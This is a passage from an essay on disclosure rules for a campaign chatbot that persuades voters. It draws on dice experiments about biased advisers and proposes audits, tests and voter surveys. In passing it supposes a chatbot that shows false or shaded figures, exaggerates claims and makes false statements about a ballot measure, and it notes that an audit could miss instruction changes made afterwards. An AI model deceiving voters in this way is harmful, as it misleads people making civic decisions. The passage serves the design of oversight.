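Disclosure by a third party reduces the pressure. In another of the dice experiments, 84% of people followed the adviser's self-interested recommendation when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, but only 52% did when they learned of it from someone else. That is about the same as the 53% who followed such advice without any disclosure in the first experiment. Comparing across experiments is rough, but it suggests that third-party disclosure avoided the harm of disclosure in person without adding much protection. Letting people reconsider after the adviser had left had a similar effect, reducing compliance from 88% to 50%. In the voter's case, the election authority could send her the notice a day before the chatbot asks for a commitment.

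An auditor can compare a disclosure with the instructions, data and tests behind it. Checking Maya's bar against the stored estimate would expose the false version immediately, and the shaded version as soon as the two figures differed. The designers' records might then show why they used 30%. The campaign's records might show whether it rejected one of its six notices that was clearer but won less support.

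Licensing is also easier to test for in chatbots than in doctors. An auditor can run the same conversations with and without a notice, tell the chatbot when there is one, and count the exaggerated claims. If the notice makes the chatbot exaggerate more, the campaign should fix this before texting anyone. This test would miss any changes staff make to the chatbot's instructions after the notice goes out, so the auditor would need to return during the campaign.

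None of this shows whether voters understand the notice. The regulator could ask a sample of them afterwards who sent the messages, what the sender wanted and what the messages left out. The regulator should write the questions, because a campaign that wrote them could easily design its notice to fit. It should also check whether voters can tell the chatbot's true claims about the measure from its false ones.

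Even voters who understand the notice may have no way to check the chatbot's claims. In Robertson's experiments, disclosure improved people's decisions when they could also consult an unbiased adviser, and access to such an adviser mattered more than anything else he tested. But people were poor judges of when they needed one. The notice could therefore include the official summary of the measure, with the rules of the exemption, instead of leaving the voter to look for it.
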